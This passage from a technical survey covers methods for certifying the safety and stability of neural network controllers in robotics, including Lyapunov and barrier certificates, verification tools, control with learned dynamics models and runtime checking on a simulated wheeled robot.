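Yang and colleagues introduced this formulation with a simple example. A system in the plane moves from x to 0.9x at each step, V is the squared distance from the origin, and B is the square from −1 to 1. The old method certifies only the disc inside the square, with an area of 3.14, while the new one certifies the whole square, with an area of 4. The difference was greater for a planar quadrotor, a simplified drone that moves only in a vertical plane. Under the old condition, a gradient search could always find violations during training, so training never produced a candidate worth verifying.

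### Training a controller and its certificate together

For the robot on a line, it was easy to guess V. For a drone with a neural controller, Yang and colleagues train V and the controller at the same time. They choose a form for V that meets the first two conditions automatically:

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁

Here φ is a network, R is a matrix that training adjusts, I is the identity matrix, ε is a small positive number, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Both terms are zero at x*, and the second is positive everywhere else. They also shift the controller's output so that at x* it gives exactly the command that keeps the robot there. Only the fall of V remains to be proved. The training then works like this:

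1. Start with a small box B and random states in it.
2. Move these states uphill along the gradient of the violation, to find places where V fails to fall or the robot leaves B. These are the counterexamples.
3. Add the counterexamples to the training data and adjust the controller and V together to reduce the violations at all the states collected so far.
4. Repeat, gradually enlarging B.
5. When the search finds no more counterexamples, run α,β-CROWN on the whole box, and try different values of ρ to find the largest one it can prove.

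Step 3 also needs to reward a larger region. Otherwise, training could satisfy the condition by making V larger than ρ almost everywhere, which would leave a region too small to be useful. Yang and colleagues therefore choose states that they want the certificate to cover and penalise the networks if V is above ρ at those states.

Earlier methods ran an exact solver in every round to find counterexamples. The gradient search needs far less computation, and missing some violations is acceptable because the verifier checks the result at the end. But removing counterexamples doesn't tighten the verifier's bounds, so proving that a network satisfies the condition everywhere can still take hours of splitting.

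In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) divide B into small boxes, compute an upper bound on the violation in each, and train directly to lower those bounds. This is possible because the computation is differentiable. After each pass, their program splits the boxes it still can't verify. For the planar quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million. By the end of training, 95.6 per cent of them passed without further splits, and α,β-CROWN verified the rest. The verifier can start from the boxes produced during training instead of splitting B again. The tutorial recommends the same approach.

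### Which systems have certificates

The tutorial has no table of results, but the two papers on training do. Their systems include a pendulum balanced upright, a vehicle that follows a path, a pole balanced on a cart, and two simplified aircraft. The table gives the volume of the certified region S and the share of B that it fills, a share calculated from the published volumes and box sizes.

| System | State variables | Verification time, Yang and colleagues | Verification time, Shi and colleagues | Certified region, Yang and colleagues | Certified region, Shi and colleagues | Share of B, Shi and colleagues |
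|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 239 | 505 | 88% |
| Path tracking, wide steering limit | 2 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 18.3 | 20.8 | 58% |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 6.26 | 12.2 | 52% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | – | 2.7 s | – | 1.35 | 8% |
| Planar take-off aircraft | 6 | – | 16 s | – | 47.0 | 0.9% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 3.29 | 54.4 | 1.0% |
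| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% |

Volumes are hard to interpret when there are many state variables. Shi and colleagues' certified region for the lidar quadrotor is 164 times larger than the earlier one, but in eight dimensions that corresponds to less than twice the width in each direction. A region that fills 1 per cent of a six-dimensional box has the same volume as a box 46 per cent as wide in every direction. So the small shares in the last rows are less bad than they look, and the large improvement factors are less impressive.

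The lidar quadrotor measures distances along six rays, and a second network, called an observer, estimates the drone's state from them. Four of the eight variables describe the drone and the other four describe the error in the estimate, so the certificate covers the controller and the observer together. This is a stronger result than a proof for a controller that receives the true state. But the box extends only 10 centimetres above and below the target height, and the measurements have no noise.

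Shi and colleagues' verifier took 49 seconds on the planar quadrotor when it started from the boxes left over from training, and 144 seconds without them. On the lidar quadrotor, it hadn't finished after 12 hours without them. The tutorial claims a more modest gain on the planar quadrotor, with a model that is five times faster to verify. Training took between two minutes and two hours, often longer than with Yang and colleagues' method, so the total saving is clear only for the largest system.

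Eight state variables are few for a robot. A six-joint arm has twelve, an angle and a speed for each joint, and a drone that moves in three dimensions also has twelve. For the lidar quadrotor, α,β-CROWN examined 2.7 billion pieces, almost a million per second. That is about as many as you would get by cutting each of the eight variables into 15 parts. Cutting twelve variables the same way would give about 10¹⁴ pieces and take almost five years at the same speed. This is only a rough estimate, since a good verifier doesn't split evenly, but it explains why both teams name dimension as the main limit.

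Training also gets harder in high dimensions. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) points out that the region of attraction then fills a tiny share of the training box, so randomly chosen states almost always lie outside it. Its method instead uses gradients to choose training states and enlarges the box as training goes on.

Yang and colleagues also found that an earlier verification program for the take-off aircraft had skipped parts of the box. Once they fixed the program, the earlier training method no longer produced a valid certificate for that system.

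### Exact checks for ReLU barrier functions

The tutorial states the barrier condition for continuous time:

∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ −α·h(x) for every x in B with h(x) ≥ 0,

where f(x) is the rate at which the state changes and α is a positive constant. At the edge of the safe set, where h is zero, the condition requires that h isn't falling. The tutorial also covers control barrier functions, which don't belong to a particular controller. They show that at every safe state at least one permitted command meets the condition. If the motion depends linearly on the command, the verifier only has to try the extreme commands. A drone with two rotors, each with a minimum and a maximum thrust, has four of these.

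If h is a ReLU network, a verifier can also use the fact that h is piecewise linear. For example, h(x, y) = 1 − |x| − |y| needs four ReLU neurons, and its safe set is a diamond. Each of the four edges lies in a single linear piece, where the gradient of h is constant. An exact verifier checks the edges one by one and treats the corners separately, because h has no gradient there.

*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) is an early example of this approach. Its weakness is that a larger network in more dimensions can have a huge number of pieces along the edge of its safe set. In *SEEV*, Zhang, Gao and Qin (2024) reduce the work. During training, they penalise networks that have many pieces at the edge, and during verification, they first try a quick over-approximation on each piece.

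*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) presents a necessary and sufficient condition for a ReLU barrier certificate to be valid. A failed check therefore always means that the certificate is invalid, so the training program can safely use the failure to correct it. Li and colleagues object that methods for one type of certificate are hard to transfer to others. This seems a fair reason to start with the general tool and switch to an exact method if the general one keeps returning "unknown" for a ReLU barrier function.

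### Certificates without a dynamics model

To judge an action with a barrier function h, a robot must predict the next state and compute h there, which requires a model of its own motion. Changliu Liu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University avoid this step with a function Q(x, u), which rates a state x and an action u together. A safety filter can then compute Q for a proposed action and replace the action if the value indicates danger.

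*Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) describes how to train and verify such a filter. The method first trains Q on an existing policy, then searches for states that violate the conditions for a valid filter and retrains Q on them until it finds no more. It then trains a second network to pick the action that is safest according to Q. Verifying the two networks together is easier than searching all possible actions at every state. The abstract on the group's CMU page reports verified filters for four standard control problems.

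The term "model-free" fits the filter on the robot better than it fits the proof. The conditions relate the value of Q at one state to its value at the next, so proving that they hold at every state requires some description of where each action leads.

The group's implicit safe set algorithm also queries a simulator instead of using explicit equations for the robot's motion. It constructs a barrier certificate and a safeguard that corrects unsafe actions while a policy is learning. On Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks, it had no safety violations and earned about 95 per cent of the reward of leading safe-learning methods. However, it needs an accurate simulator. Each query also gives the outcome for only one state and action, so any guarantee for the states and actions between those queried depends on an assumption about how smoothly outcomes vary.

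### Building stability into the network

If a network's structure guarantees a condition, that condition needs no proof. Yang and colleagues built in two of the three Lyapunov conditions this way. One can also build in the third, that V falls, if the network's output sets the robot's motion directly. For example, a program could take the velocity that a network proposes for a robot's hand and remove any part that would make V rise. This works only if the arm can follow every velocity it receives. A drone's controller can't set the drone's velocity directly, because the rotors change it only gradually.

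Binny, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning*, guarantee fewer properties by construction. Their network learns a motion from human demonstrations and outputs a velocity for each position of the hand. They leave out the constants bᵢ in every layer of both this network and V, so the velocity and V are exactly zero at the goal. The other properties have to come from training, which must make V positive elsewhere and make it fall, and must produce a barrier function that keeps the hand away from fixed obstacles.

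Binny and colleagues then test the trained networks with conformal prediction instead of a verifier. They draw random positions and record the worst violation of any condition at each one. From these scores, they compute how likely a new random position is to satisfy all the conditions. They use the method on handwriting shapes and on movements that a person taught a Franka arm by guiding it by hand.

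A Lyapunov argument needs V to fall at every state along the way, though, whereas a statistical guarantee allows exceptions. If 10,000 random positions show no violation, then with 99.9 per cent confidence, violations fill less than 0.07 per cent of the workspace. In a workspace of one cubic metre, that could still be a cube almost 9 centimetres wide, large enough for the hand to get stuck in or to slip past the barrier. A robot near people would also need a separate collision check.

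Another way to prove that a neural controller is stable is to compare it with a controller already known to be stable. In *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022) compared a ReLU network with a slower, stable controller, using a mixed-integer solver to find the largest difference between their commands. If the slower controller can tolerate a disturbance of that size, the network is stable too. They tested the method on a power converter. The method is now mostly of historical interest, but the idea still suits cases where a network only has to imitate a trusted controller more quickly.

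### What a certified controller still needs at run time

The verifier for a certified controller doesn't have to run on the robot, so the proof can take hours without delaying commands. The robot should still check that its current state is in B and that V(x) is below ρ, which takes one pass through a small network. If a gust pushes a drone out of the certified region, the drone may still recover, but the proof no longer covers it, and it has to switch to another safe response.

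Like a proof over a fixed number of steps, a certificate depends on the equations of motion, so it may no longer hold if a drone picks up a parcel. Li and colleagues show how to allow for limited disturbances. In the example of the robot on a line, suppose each step can add an error w of up to 0.1, so the next state is 0.5x + w. At each step, V then falls by half and rises by at most 0.1, so the robot ends up within 0.2 of the equilibrium instead of exactly on it. The robot still can't leave any certified region that reaches further than 0.2 from the equilibrium. A larger disturbance needs a larger region, and for a real drone such a region may not exist.

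Shi and colleagues warn that verification may still fail after training, and suggest training for longer if it does. If that doesn't help, the box may contain too many states from which no controller could stabilise the system, the networks may be too small, or the bounds may be too loose for so many dimensions. A counterexample would rule out loose bounds as the reason that version of the networks failed, but if the verifier runs out of time, engineers have to guess which problem to fix.

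## Safe control when the robot's dynamics model is a neural network

Lyapunov and barrier functions depend on a description of how the robot moves. Engineers can write down a drone's equations of motion, but when an arm pushes an object across a table, friction and contact forces make the motion hard to capture in equations. It can be easier to record many movements and train a neural dynamics model on them.

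The robot then has to choose its actions with this network. If f is the network and dt the length of a control cycle, the predicted next state is

x′ = x + f(x, u)·dt,

where x is the present state and u the action. In each cycle, the robot looks for the action that brings x′ closest to a target state while keeping the robot safe. With known equations that depend linearly on the action, the safe actions lie on one side of a flat boundary, and a standard solver quickly finds the best one. With a network in the problem, the safe actions can form an irregular shape that such solvers can't handle.

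Wei and Liu (2021) present MIND-SIS in *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models* and describe it as the first method for deriving safe actions from a neural network dynamics model. SIS designs a safety index before the robot starts, and MIND uses that index to choose actions while the robot runs.

### Designing a safety index

A safety index φ gives every state a score, which is zero or negative if the state is safe. It is a barrier function with the sign reversed. The robot may take an action only if

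φ(x′) ≤ max(0, φ(x) − γ·dt),

where γ is a positive constant. A robot in a safe state therefore stays safe, and the index of a robot in an unsafe state falls by at least γ·dt per step until the robot is safe again.

The simplest index for avoiding an obstacle, the required distance minus the actual distance, ignores speed. Suppose a car must stay at least 1 metre from an obstacle, drives at up to 2 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. At full speed it needs half a metre to stop. If it is heading for the obstacle at full speed from 1.1 metres away, the index is −0.1, which counts as safe, but the car can no longer brake in time to stay 1 metre away.

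Adding the speed v towards the obstacle fixes this:

φ = 1 − d + a·v,

where d is the distance and a is a constant to be chosen. Under full braking, φ changes at a rate of v − 4a, which at full speed is 2 − 4a. If a is at least 0.5, the car can always keep the index from rising. With a = 0.5, it has to start braking 2 metres from the obstacle instead of 1.5, so it gives up some room in return for always having a safe action.

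With a neural dynamics model, nobody can read the braking limit off the equations. Wei and Liu therefore choose a general formula for φ and let a program search for its constants:

1. Draw several sets of constants at random.
2. For each set, go through thousands of sampled states and count those in which no permitted action satisfies the condition on φ.
3. Draw new constants close to the sets with the lowest counts, and repeat until the count is zero.

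A count of zero doesn't rule out states between the samples that have no safe action. Wei and Liu prove that a safe action exists everywhere if the samples are close enough together and each one passes with a margin that depends on the spacing. For collision avoidance they sampled 40,000 states, or only about 14 values for each of the vehicle's four state variables, and they don't report whether this meets the condition. The constants they found also satisfy a design rule from the same group, which separately guarantees a safe action for collision avoidance in the plane. The required number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the search would be much harder for a robot arm with twelve.

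### Choosing the action with a mixed-integer program

MIND encodes the network exactly, as in the first section, with a 0/1 variable for each undecided ReLU. It uses this encoding to search for the best safe action, whereas a verifier would look for an input that breaks a specification. The current state is fixed, so the unknowns are the action, the next state, the neurons' outputs and the 0/1 variables.

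The index φ is usually curved, and the solver needs a linear condition. Wei and Liu therefore replace φ by its tangent at the present state:

∇φ(x)·f(x, u) ≤ max(−φ(x)/dt, −γ).

An appendix to their paper derives a safety margin large enough to cover the tangent's error.

The experiments with MIND used a simulated vehicle in the plane, whose actions are an acceleration and a turning rate. With a network of 100 ReLUs, choosing an action took 0.36 seconds on average, and with 200 it took 0.84 seconds. A network of 150 ReLUs took longer than either, 1.24 seconds, because it had three hidden layers instead of two. The target paths came from the network itself, so the vehicle could follow them perfectly, and MIND's error was below 10⁻⁸. Trying 100,000 random actions per step took 2 to 10 seconds and left an average error of 0.012. A general nonlinear solver, Ipopt, took about 0.03 to 0.04 seconds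 but often got stuck on poor actions, with an average error of almost 1.9.

Wei and Liu then ran 100 random tasks with an obstacle and 100 in which the vehicle had to follow a target within a range of distances. With the learned index, the vehicle had no violations in either set and always had a safe action available. An index with hand-tuned constants also led to no violations, but in 11 per cent of the obstacle tasks and 18 per cent of the following tasks the vehicle reached a state where no action satisfied the condition. The simple distance index failed in every obstacle task, partly because of the starting states Wei and Liu chose.

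They stopped their tests of larger networks at 2 seconds per action because they consider real-time control impossible beyond that point. This limit is generous, because at its top speed the vehicle covers 4 units of distance in 2 seconds, while a later study with the same vehicle required a clearance of only 0.5 units from the obstacle. Even so, a four-layer network with 100 neurons per layer exceeded the limit.

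Wei and Liu argue that smaller networks may be good enough for complex robots. Most of their smaller networks predicted the vehicle's motion better than a two-layer network with 500 neurons per layer, a size that other researchers had used for a four-legged robot with 111 state variables. But the comparison used only the vehicle, so it gives little evidence of how well a small network would predict a legged robot's motion.

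### Faster choices with looser bounds

*Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation* (Hu, Lan and Liu, 2024) presents BOND, a method that removes the 0/1 variables. BOND only requires each neuron's output to be at least 0, at least the neuron's input z, and at most a Bernstein polynomial, a type of curve that gets closer to the ReLU as its degree rises.

The polynomial of degree 1 is the straight line that linear bound propagation uses. For a neuron whose input lies between −3 and 5, the polynomial of degree 2 is

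(2(5 − z)(z + 3) + 5(z + 3)²)/64.

At z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0, the straight line allows outputs up to 1.88 and the curve allows up to 1.17.

The solver can now pick any neuron outputs between the bounds. It may choose an action because some next state within the bounds is close to the target, even though the network would predict a different one. The vehicle then follows its target less closely. To keep the vehicle safe, BOND requires the condition on φ to hold for every next state that the bounds allow. These states include the network's prediction, so the action is safe under the model.

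This condition is stricter than MIND's, so an index designed for MIND may leave no safe action. In one run with the old index and BOND's bounds, the vehicle hit the obstacle. Hu and colleagues therefore repeat the offline search using the most dangerous next state that the bounds allow. The new search took 19.4 hours, compared with 4.57 hours for the original index, but is needed only once per model and task.

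They tested both methods on the same vehicle, using networks with 100 neurons per layer. The table gives the average time in seconds per action when the solver minimises the squared distance to the target state. The error is the distance between the next state the solver planned and the state the vehicle reached.

| Task | Layers | MIND-SIS, time | BOND degree 1, time | BOND degree 2, time | BOND degree 1, error | BOND degree 2, error |
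|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding an obstacle | 2 | 0.058 | 0.0085 | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.026 |
| Avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 0.338 | 0.022 | 0.577 | 0.034 | 0.019 |
| Avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 226 | 0.211 | 2.05 | 0.040 | 0.027 |
| Following a target | 2 | 0.052 | 0.0071 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Following a target | 3 | 0.267 | 0.022 | 0.503 | 0.042 | 0.025 |
| Following a target | 4 | 52.8 | 0.455 | 2.08 | 0.050 | 0.048 |

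Hu and colleagues summarise the speed-up as 10 to 100 times. In the table, the speed-up for degree 1 ranges from about 7 times with two layers to about 1,000 times with four. Degree 2 gave smaller errors but was slower than the exact method on the three-layer networks, because its curved constraints make the problem non-convex. Degree 1 seems the better choice for a moving robot.

They don't state a control cycle in seconds, but a useful comparison is a drone that needs a new command every 0.02 seconds. BOND with degree 1 is fast enough for the two-layer networks, slightly too slow for the three-layer ones, and 10 to 20 times too slow for the four-layer ones. If the solver minimises the sum of absolute differences instead of the squared distance, the three-layer networks take only 0.007 to 0.008 seconds. For a car with a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the three-layer networks are fast enough with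 either objective. But these times are averages over ten runs of about 100 steps each, so some steps may take longer, and a robot needs a safe response for any cycle in which the solver doesn't finish.

The program is also less strict than the theory. It estimates the highest possible value of the index by sampling, which can underestimate it, and it uses a tunable constant as the margin for the tangent's error. A "safe" action could therefore occasionally break the condition even in the model. Computing the upper bound by bound propagation would prevent the underestimates but might be slower.

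### Training a controller together with its proof

Another way to avoid a slow solver is to train a neural controller in advance and verify it together with the dynamics network. The robot then only has to evaluate the controller in each cycle. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, do this with the bounds from α,β-CROWN:

1. Start with a controller from safe reinforcement learning, which penalises safety violations but doesn't prove their absence. Divide the starting region into cells.
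2. Compute a box that contains every state the robot can reach from each cell after one step. If a box touches an unsafe state, retrain the controller to move the box away from it.
3. Repeat this for two steps, three steps and so on. Keep training on cells whose boxes came close to danger at earlier steps, so that later changes don't undo the progress.
4. Verify the whole period. For cells that still fail, train further controllers from the first one.

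When the robot starts, it picks the controller that passed the verification for its starting state.

Bounding many steps at once takes a lot of memory, so the program works in stages and uses the boxes from one stage as the starting sets for the next. In the lane-following task, this reduced the time for 20 rounds of training over 20 steps from 185.5 to 24.8 seconds.

The table shows how many steps Wu and colleagues could prove safe from the entire starting region. The last column gives the best result among five other training methods.

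| Task | State variables | ReLUs in the dynamics network | Steps proved safe | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | 3 | 16 | 80 | 8 |
| Driving around moving obstacles | 4 | 20 | 50 | 13 |
| Planar drone, fixed obstacles | 6 | 12 | 50 | 14 |
| Planar drone, moving obstacles | 6 | 12 | 50 | 8 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 32 | 15 | 4 |

The drones receive a command every 0.02 seconds, so the proofs cover one second of flight for the planar drone and 0.3 seconds for the three-dimensional one. The starting regions are fairly large, though. The planar drone can start anywhere along a line one metre long, with small variations in the other variables, compared with a box 5 centimetres wide for the competition's unicycle.

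Training for verification made a clear difference. With moving obstacles, another method's controller for the planar drone was safe in 99.6 per cent of simulated runs, but the verifier couldn't prove it safe for 50 steps from any part of the starting region. Wu and colleagues' controllers passed the verifier and had no violations over 500 steps from 10 million sampled starting states. They usually performed about as well as the others, but in lane following their reward was 44 per cent below the best method's. The extra controllers mattered most for the drone in three dimensions, where a single controller could be verified for only 74.7 per cent of the starting region.

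The dynamics networks are very small because the verifier has to bound a new copy of the network for every step. The largest has 32 ReLUs, compared with 100 to 200 in most of the MIND-SIS tests. A network of this size may be accurate enough for a drone with simple aerodynamics, but probably not for an arm that handles objects.

### Reachable sets in the planner of a real robot arm

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, made reachability fast enough to use while a robot is moving. Their tool, DiffReach, describes each reachable set by a linear formula in the starting values plus an interval for the remaining error. Some earlier tools turned the set into a box whenever they switched between the equations of motion and a network. This loses the connections between variables, which is also why the cart's boxes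 swelled. DiffReach gives the upper and lower bounds on a network the same slope, so the network's output fits into the same linear formula without a box.

Because the formulas for all sets have the same size, a graphics card can process many sets at once. For a dynamics network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons, DiffReach computed sets over ten steps about 100 times faster than a method that bounds all ten steps together, and its sets were only slightly larger. In another test, splitting the starting set into eight pieces reduced the volume of the result by 70 per cent and raised the time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds.

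The program can also compute how a reachable set's size depends on the network's weights. Shen and Chou use this in training to penalise large reachable sets as well as wrong predictions. The resulting networks predicted almost as accurately as ordinary ones and had much smaller reachable sets.

While the robot runs, a planner samples many possible action sequences. For each one, it predicts the path and computes the set of states the robot could reach if its starting state differed slightly from the one assumed. The planner penalizes a sequence if this set is too large or touches an unsafe region, but it can still pick an unsafe sequence if all the alternatives score worse. A shield that checked the chosen sequence before the robot carried it out would prevent this.

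Shen and Chou demonstrated the planner on a Kuka iiwa arm that pushed a T-shaped block around a forbidden area. It made about ten plans per second on a powerful graphics card, or five when it also refined the best plan. They trained a second network to follow the plans at a higher rate. This setup is fast enough for slow pushing. The planner is the only one of these methods tested on a real robot, but the test was a single demonstration without a success rate. In simulation, the planner succeeded more often than one without reachable sets when disturbances were large, especially with a drone, and about equally often when they were small.

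DiffReach also bounded the motion of six connected drones, with 72 state variables in total, over 100 steps in 0.2 seconds. This is impressive for a reachability tool, but Shen and Chou don't say that the test used a learned dynamics model. Long periods remain difficult. When Shen and Chou made the period five times longer for a single drone with a neural controller, the computed sets became infinitely large in 42 per cent of cases, or 24 per cent with splitting.

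### When the model is wrong

All these guarantees are about the learned model. Suppose the model in the earlier car example predicts braking at 4 metres per second squared, but a wet floor limits it to 3. At full speed, the index φ = 1 − d + 0.5v then rises by 0.5 per second under full braking instead of staying constant as the model predicts. If engineers knew that the car could always brake at 3 or more, they could raise a from 0.5 to 2/3. The car would then start braking 2.33 metres from the obstacle instead of 2, and the guarantee would hold on the wet floor too.

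The model's prediction error matters more if a proof covers many steps without a new measurement. Suppose each prediction adds at most 1 centimetre of error. If earlier errors neither grow nor shrink, the total can reach 50 centimetres after 50 steps. If the robot's motion enlarges them by 10 per cent per step, the total can reach 11.6 metres. If the controller shrinks them by 10 per cent per step, the total stays below 10 centimetres. MIND-SIS and BOND measure the state again before every action, so they only have to allow for one step's error at a time. The 50-step proofs of Wu and colleagues would have to allow for the accumulated error.

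None of the four papers proves a bound on the error between the learned model and the real system. Wei and Liu avoided mismatch by using the learned network itself to simulate the vehicle, and they warn that the actions their method chooses may be unsafe on the real system. Hu and colleagues also leave mismatch to future work. Wu and colleagues treat the network as the true dynamics. Shen and Chou allow for errors in the starting state. They say that their guarantees hold for the learned dynamics, but suggest adding an error bound from conformal prediction. They trained their model for the pushing task on simulator data, so the bound would also have to cover the difference between the simulator and the real table.

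Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *System-level Safety Guard*, include the model's uncertainty directly in a mixed-integer program that chooses the robot's actions, and they tested the method on simulated robot navigation. The guarantee holds for the real robot only if the assumed uncertainty covers the model's actual error, which is hard to ensure. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026), for example, adds a margin to the safety condition proportional to δ, the largest difference between the learned and the true motion anywhere in the operating region. The proof is sound if δ is correct, but δ is estimated from measurements, which can miss the largest error.

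Conformal prediction doesn't require δ, but its guarantee is only probabilistic. The method in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) compares the model's predictions with real trajectories and enlarges the reachable set at each step by a calibrated error. The simplest version adds up the chances, at each step, that the real state falls outside the enlarged set. To keep the total within 5 per cent over 50 steps, the chance at each step can be at most 0.1 per cent, which requires at least 999 recorded trajectories. The method can also use a less conservative bound for the whole trajectory.

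*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) applies the same idea to planning. If the calibrated limit on how far the real path strays from the planned one is 10 centimetres, for example, the robot plans to stay 10 centimetres further from every obstacle. The real path then avoids the obstacles with the chosen probability. In the remaining cases, it can stray much further than the limit because, as *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out, a conformal region may leave out states far from the others.

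The calibration also assumes that the robot keeps working under the same conditions. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports tests at a friction coefficient of 0.70, using models learned from data at 1.0. A planner on its own was unsafe on 7 of 16 test layouts, compared with 1 when a learned safety filter corrected its actions. The robot also reached its goal on 11 layouts with the filter, compared with 6 without it. With only 16 layouts, the difference in safety could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The filter also had to relax its safety condition in 1 per cent of steps, about six times as often as at the original friction.

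## Checking a wheeled robot's controller while driving or in advance

A proof completed before deployment covers only the obstacles that engineers knew about. If someone later leaves a box in an empty corridor, a delivery robot's controller may drive the robot into it. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study: Runtime Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled System*, tried to prevent such collisions by running a verifier while the robot drives.

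The robot was a simulated TurtleBot 3 Burger, a small two-wheeled research robot with a top speed of 0.22 metres per second. Its laser scanner (LiDAR) measures distances from 12 centimetres to 3.6 metres in every direction. A standard program compares the scans with a map to estimate the robot's position (x and y) and heading. The neural controller receives only these three numbers and outputs a forward speed and a turning rate. It has two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons, and it learned a left turn from 100 example drives. None of those drives had an obstacle in the way, and the network has no input for detecting one.

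Keeping the laser scans out of the network makes verification much easier. In *Case Study: Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car with a Neural Network Controller*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) fed raw laser measurements into a small racing car's controller and verified it in advance. They found that the tools of the time could handle about 40 laser rays. The TurtleBot's scanner, by comparison, delivers 360 measurements per turn.

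### A check every 0.2 seconds

The TurtleBot's safety program repeats these steps while the robot drives:

1. Use the laser scans to locate obstacles, and mark the space they occupy as unsafe.
2. Run the reachability tool POLAR-Express, which uses Taylor models, to compute where the neural controller could take the robot over the next ten steps.
3. If this reachable set doesn't touch an obstacle, leave the neural controller in charge.
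4. If it does, hand over to a backup controller that steers around the obstacle. Keep checking the neural controller, and hand back as soon as its reachable set is clear.

Yang and colleagues don't give the length of a step. If it equals the 0.2 seconds between checks, ten steps cover two seconds, in which the robot can drive at most 44 centimetres. Under Henzinger and colleagues' timing rule for online monitors, a warning would then come at least 1.6 seconds before a collision if every check finishes on time, which is plenty for such a slow robot. A robot driving at 2 metres per second covers the same 44 centimetres in 0.22 seconds, so it would have to look much further ahead.

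The checks are barely fast enough to run while the robot is driving. On a laptop, a check over ten steps took less than 0.2 seconds on average, as long as the polynomials in the Taylor models had degree 3 or lower. A check over 15 steps apparently took 0.26 seconds, so the next check was due before it finished. These times are averages and individual checks can take longer, so a cautious program would treat any late check as failed and switch to the backup.

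Looking further ahead also made the robot slower. The trip times in the table are calculated from the other two columns.

| Steps per check | Trip time | Time under the backup controller | Share of the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.8 s | 21.0 s | 27.0% |
| 15 | 80.1 s | 22.4 s | 27.9% |
| 20 | 82.3 s | 25.2 s | 30.6% |
| 30 | 89.3 s | 29.0 s | 32.5% |

With a 30-step horizon, the robot detected obstacles earlier, but it also left its route earlier and returned to it later. Part of the extra caution was unnecessary, because over-approximation errors build up over the extra steps. The 30-step checks also ran less often, so the robot drove further between checks. With the short horizon, the checks can miss an obstacle until the robot is close.

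With the ten-step setting, the robot got around one obstacle and then several, switching controllers repeatedly. Yang and colleagues describe these runs as safe throughout but don't say how many they did, so readers can't calculate a failure rate.

It's also unclear how much the verifier added in these tests. The paper describes each reachable set as starting from the robot's current state and gives no margin for errors in the estimated position. If there was none, the model allowed only one future path, and simulating the next ten steps would have found it in far less time. Computing a whole set becomes worthwhile when the position is uncertain or the wheels may slip, and Yang and colleagues name such uncertainties as future work. Moving obstacles would need a further change, because the program treats each obstacle as fixed. For people, the unsafe sets would have to grow with time, as they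 do in the shield for robot arms.

The missing hardware test matters for the same reason. Ivanov and colleagues did drive a real car to see how well verification predicted its behaviour. In surroundings similar to the modelled ones, verification results correlated closely with safe driving. They also documented patterns of faulty laser readings, which a proof about an ideal scanner doesn't cover.

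### The backup controller is only assumed to be safe

Engineers call this arrangement a Simplex architecture. A capable but unproven controller normally runs the system, and a simpler, verified one takes over when necessary. In the TurtleBot study, Yang and colleagues did not verify the simpler controller, but assumed that it always leads the robot safely around the obstacle to a place where the network can resume control.

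The backup drives the robot counterclockwise around the obstacle's centre at a fixed distance d. The command also moves the robot towards the obstacle if it is further away than d, and away from it if it is closer. The calculation uses the position of only one obstacle, so the robot could hit another box or a wall while circling the first. The formula measures d from the obstacle's centre, and obstacles vary in size, so d must be large enough for the largest one.

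The return to the neural controller can fail too. The network learned only from drives along the normal route, and the detour may leave the robot somewhere those drives never went. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the network may be unable to recover from there. The check before the handover shows only that the robot won't hit a known obstacle in the next ten steps, not that it will ever finish its turn.

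For a robot this slow, braking to a stop, as the shielded robot arm does, seems easier to trust as a backup, at least among obstacles that don't move. The robot would still need a planner to find a way around the obstacle, but the planner could run slowly while the robot is stopped.

### Verifying the follower instead of the planner

POLAR-Express could almost keep up with the TurtleBot because the robot's network has just 128 hidden neurons. Many newer robots choose their routes with generative motion planners, which are far larger. These planners learn from example paths and generate new ones, sometimes from a photograph and a written instruction. Some are diffusion models, like the pedestrian predictor MID. Others use flow matching, which also starts from random noise but learns a velocity that moves it towards a realistic path.

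Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, write that these planners often contain millions of neurons, while verification tools can handle only a few hundred. The largest image classifier in VNN-COMP is much bigger than that, but the proofs about it cover a single pass through the network, not a closed loop. Shen and Chou make the same distinction, writing that fast bound propagation scales to large networks but was designed mainly for static checks.

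Nath and colleagues show that a planner's computed reachable sets can grow without limit even while its simulated paths stay within bounds. Their planner had three hidden layers of 256 neurons, which is very small by current standards.

They avoid the problem by taking the planner out of the loop. The planner draws a path once, and from then on the path is a fixed list of points p₁, p₂, … that a much smaller network follows. At step k, with the robot in state xₖ, the small network receives

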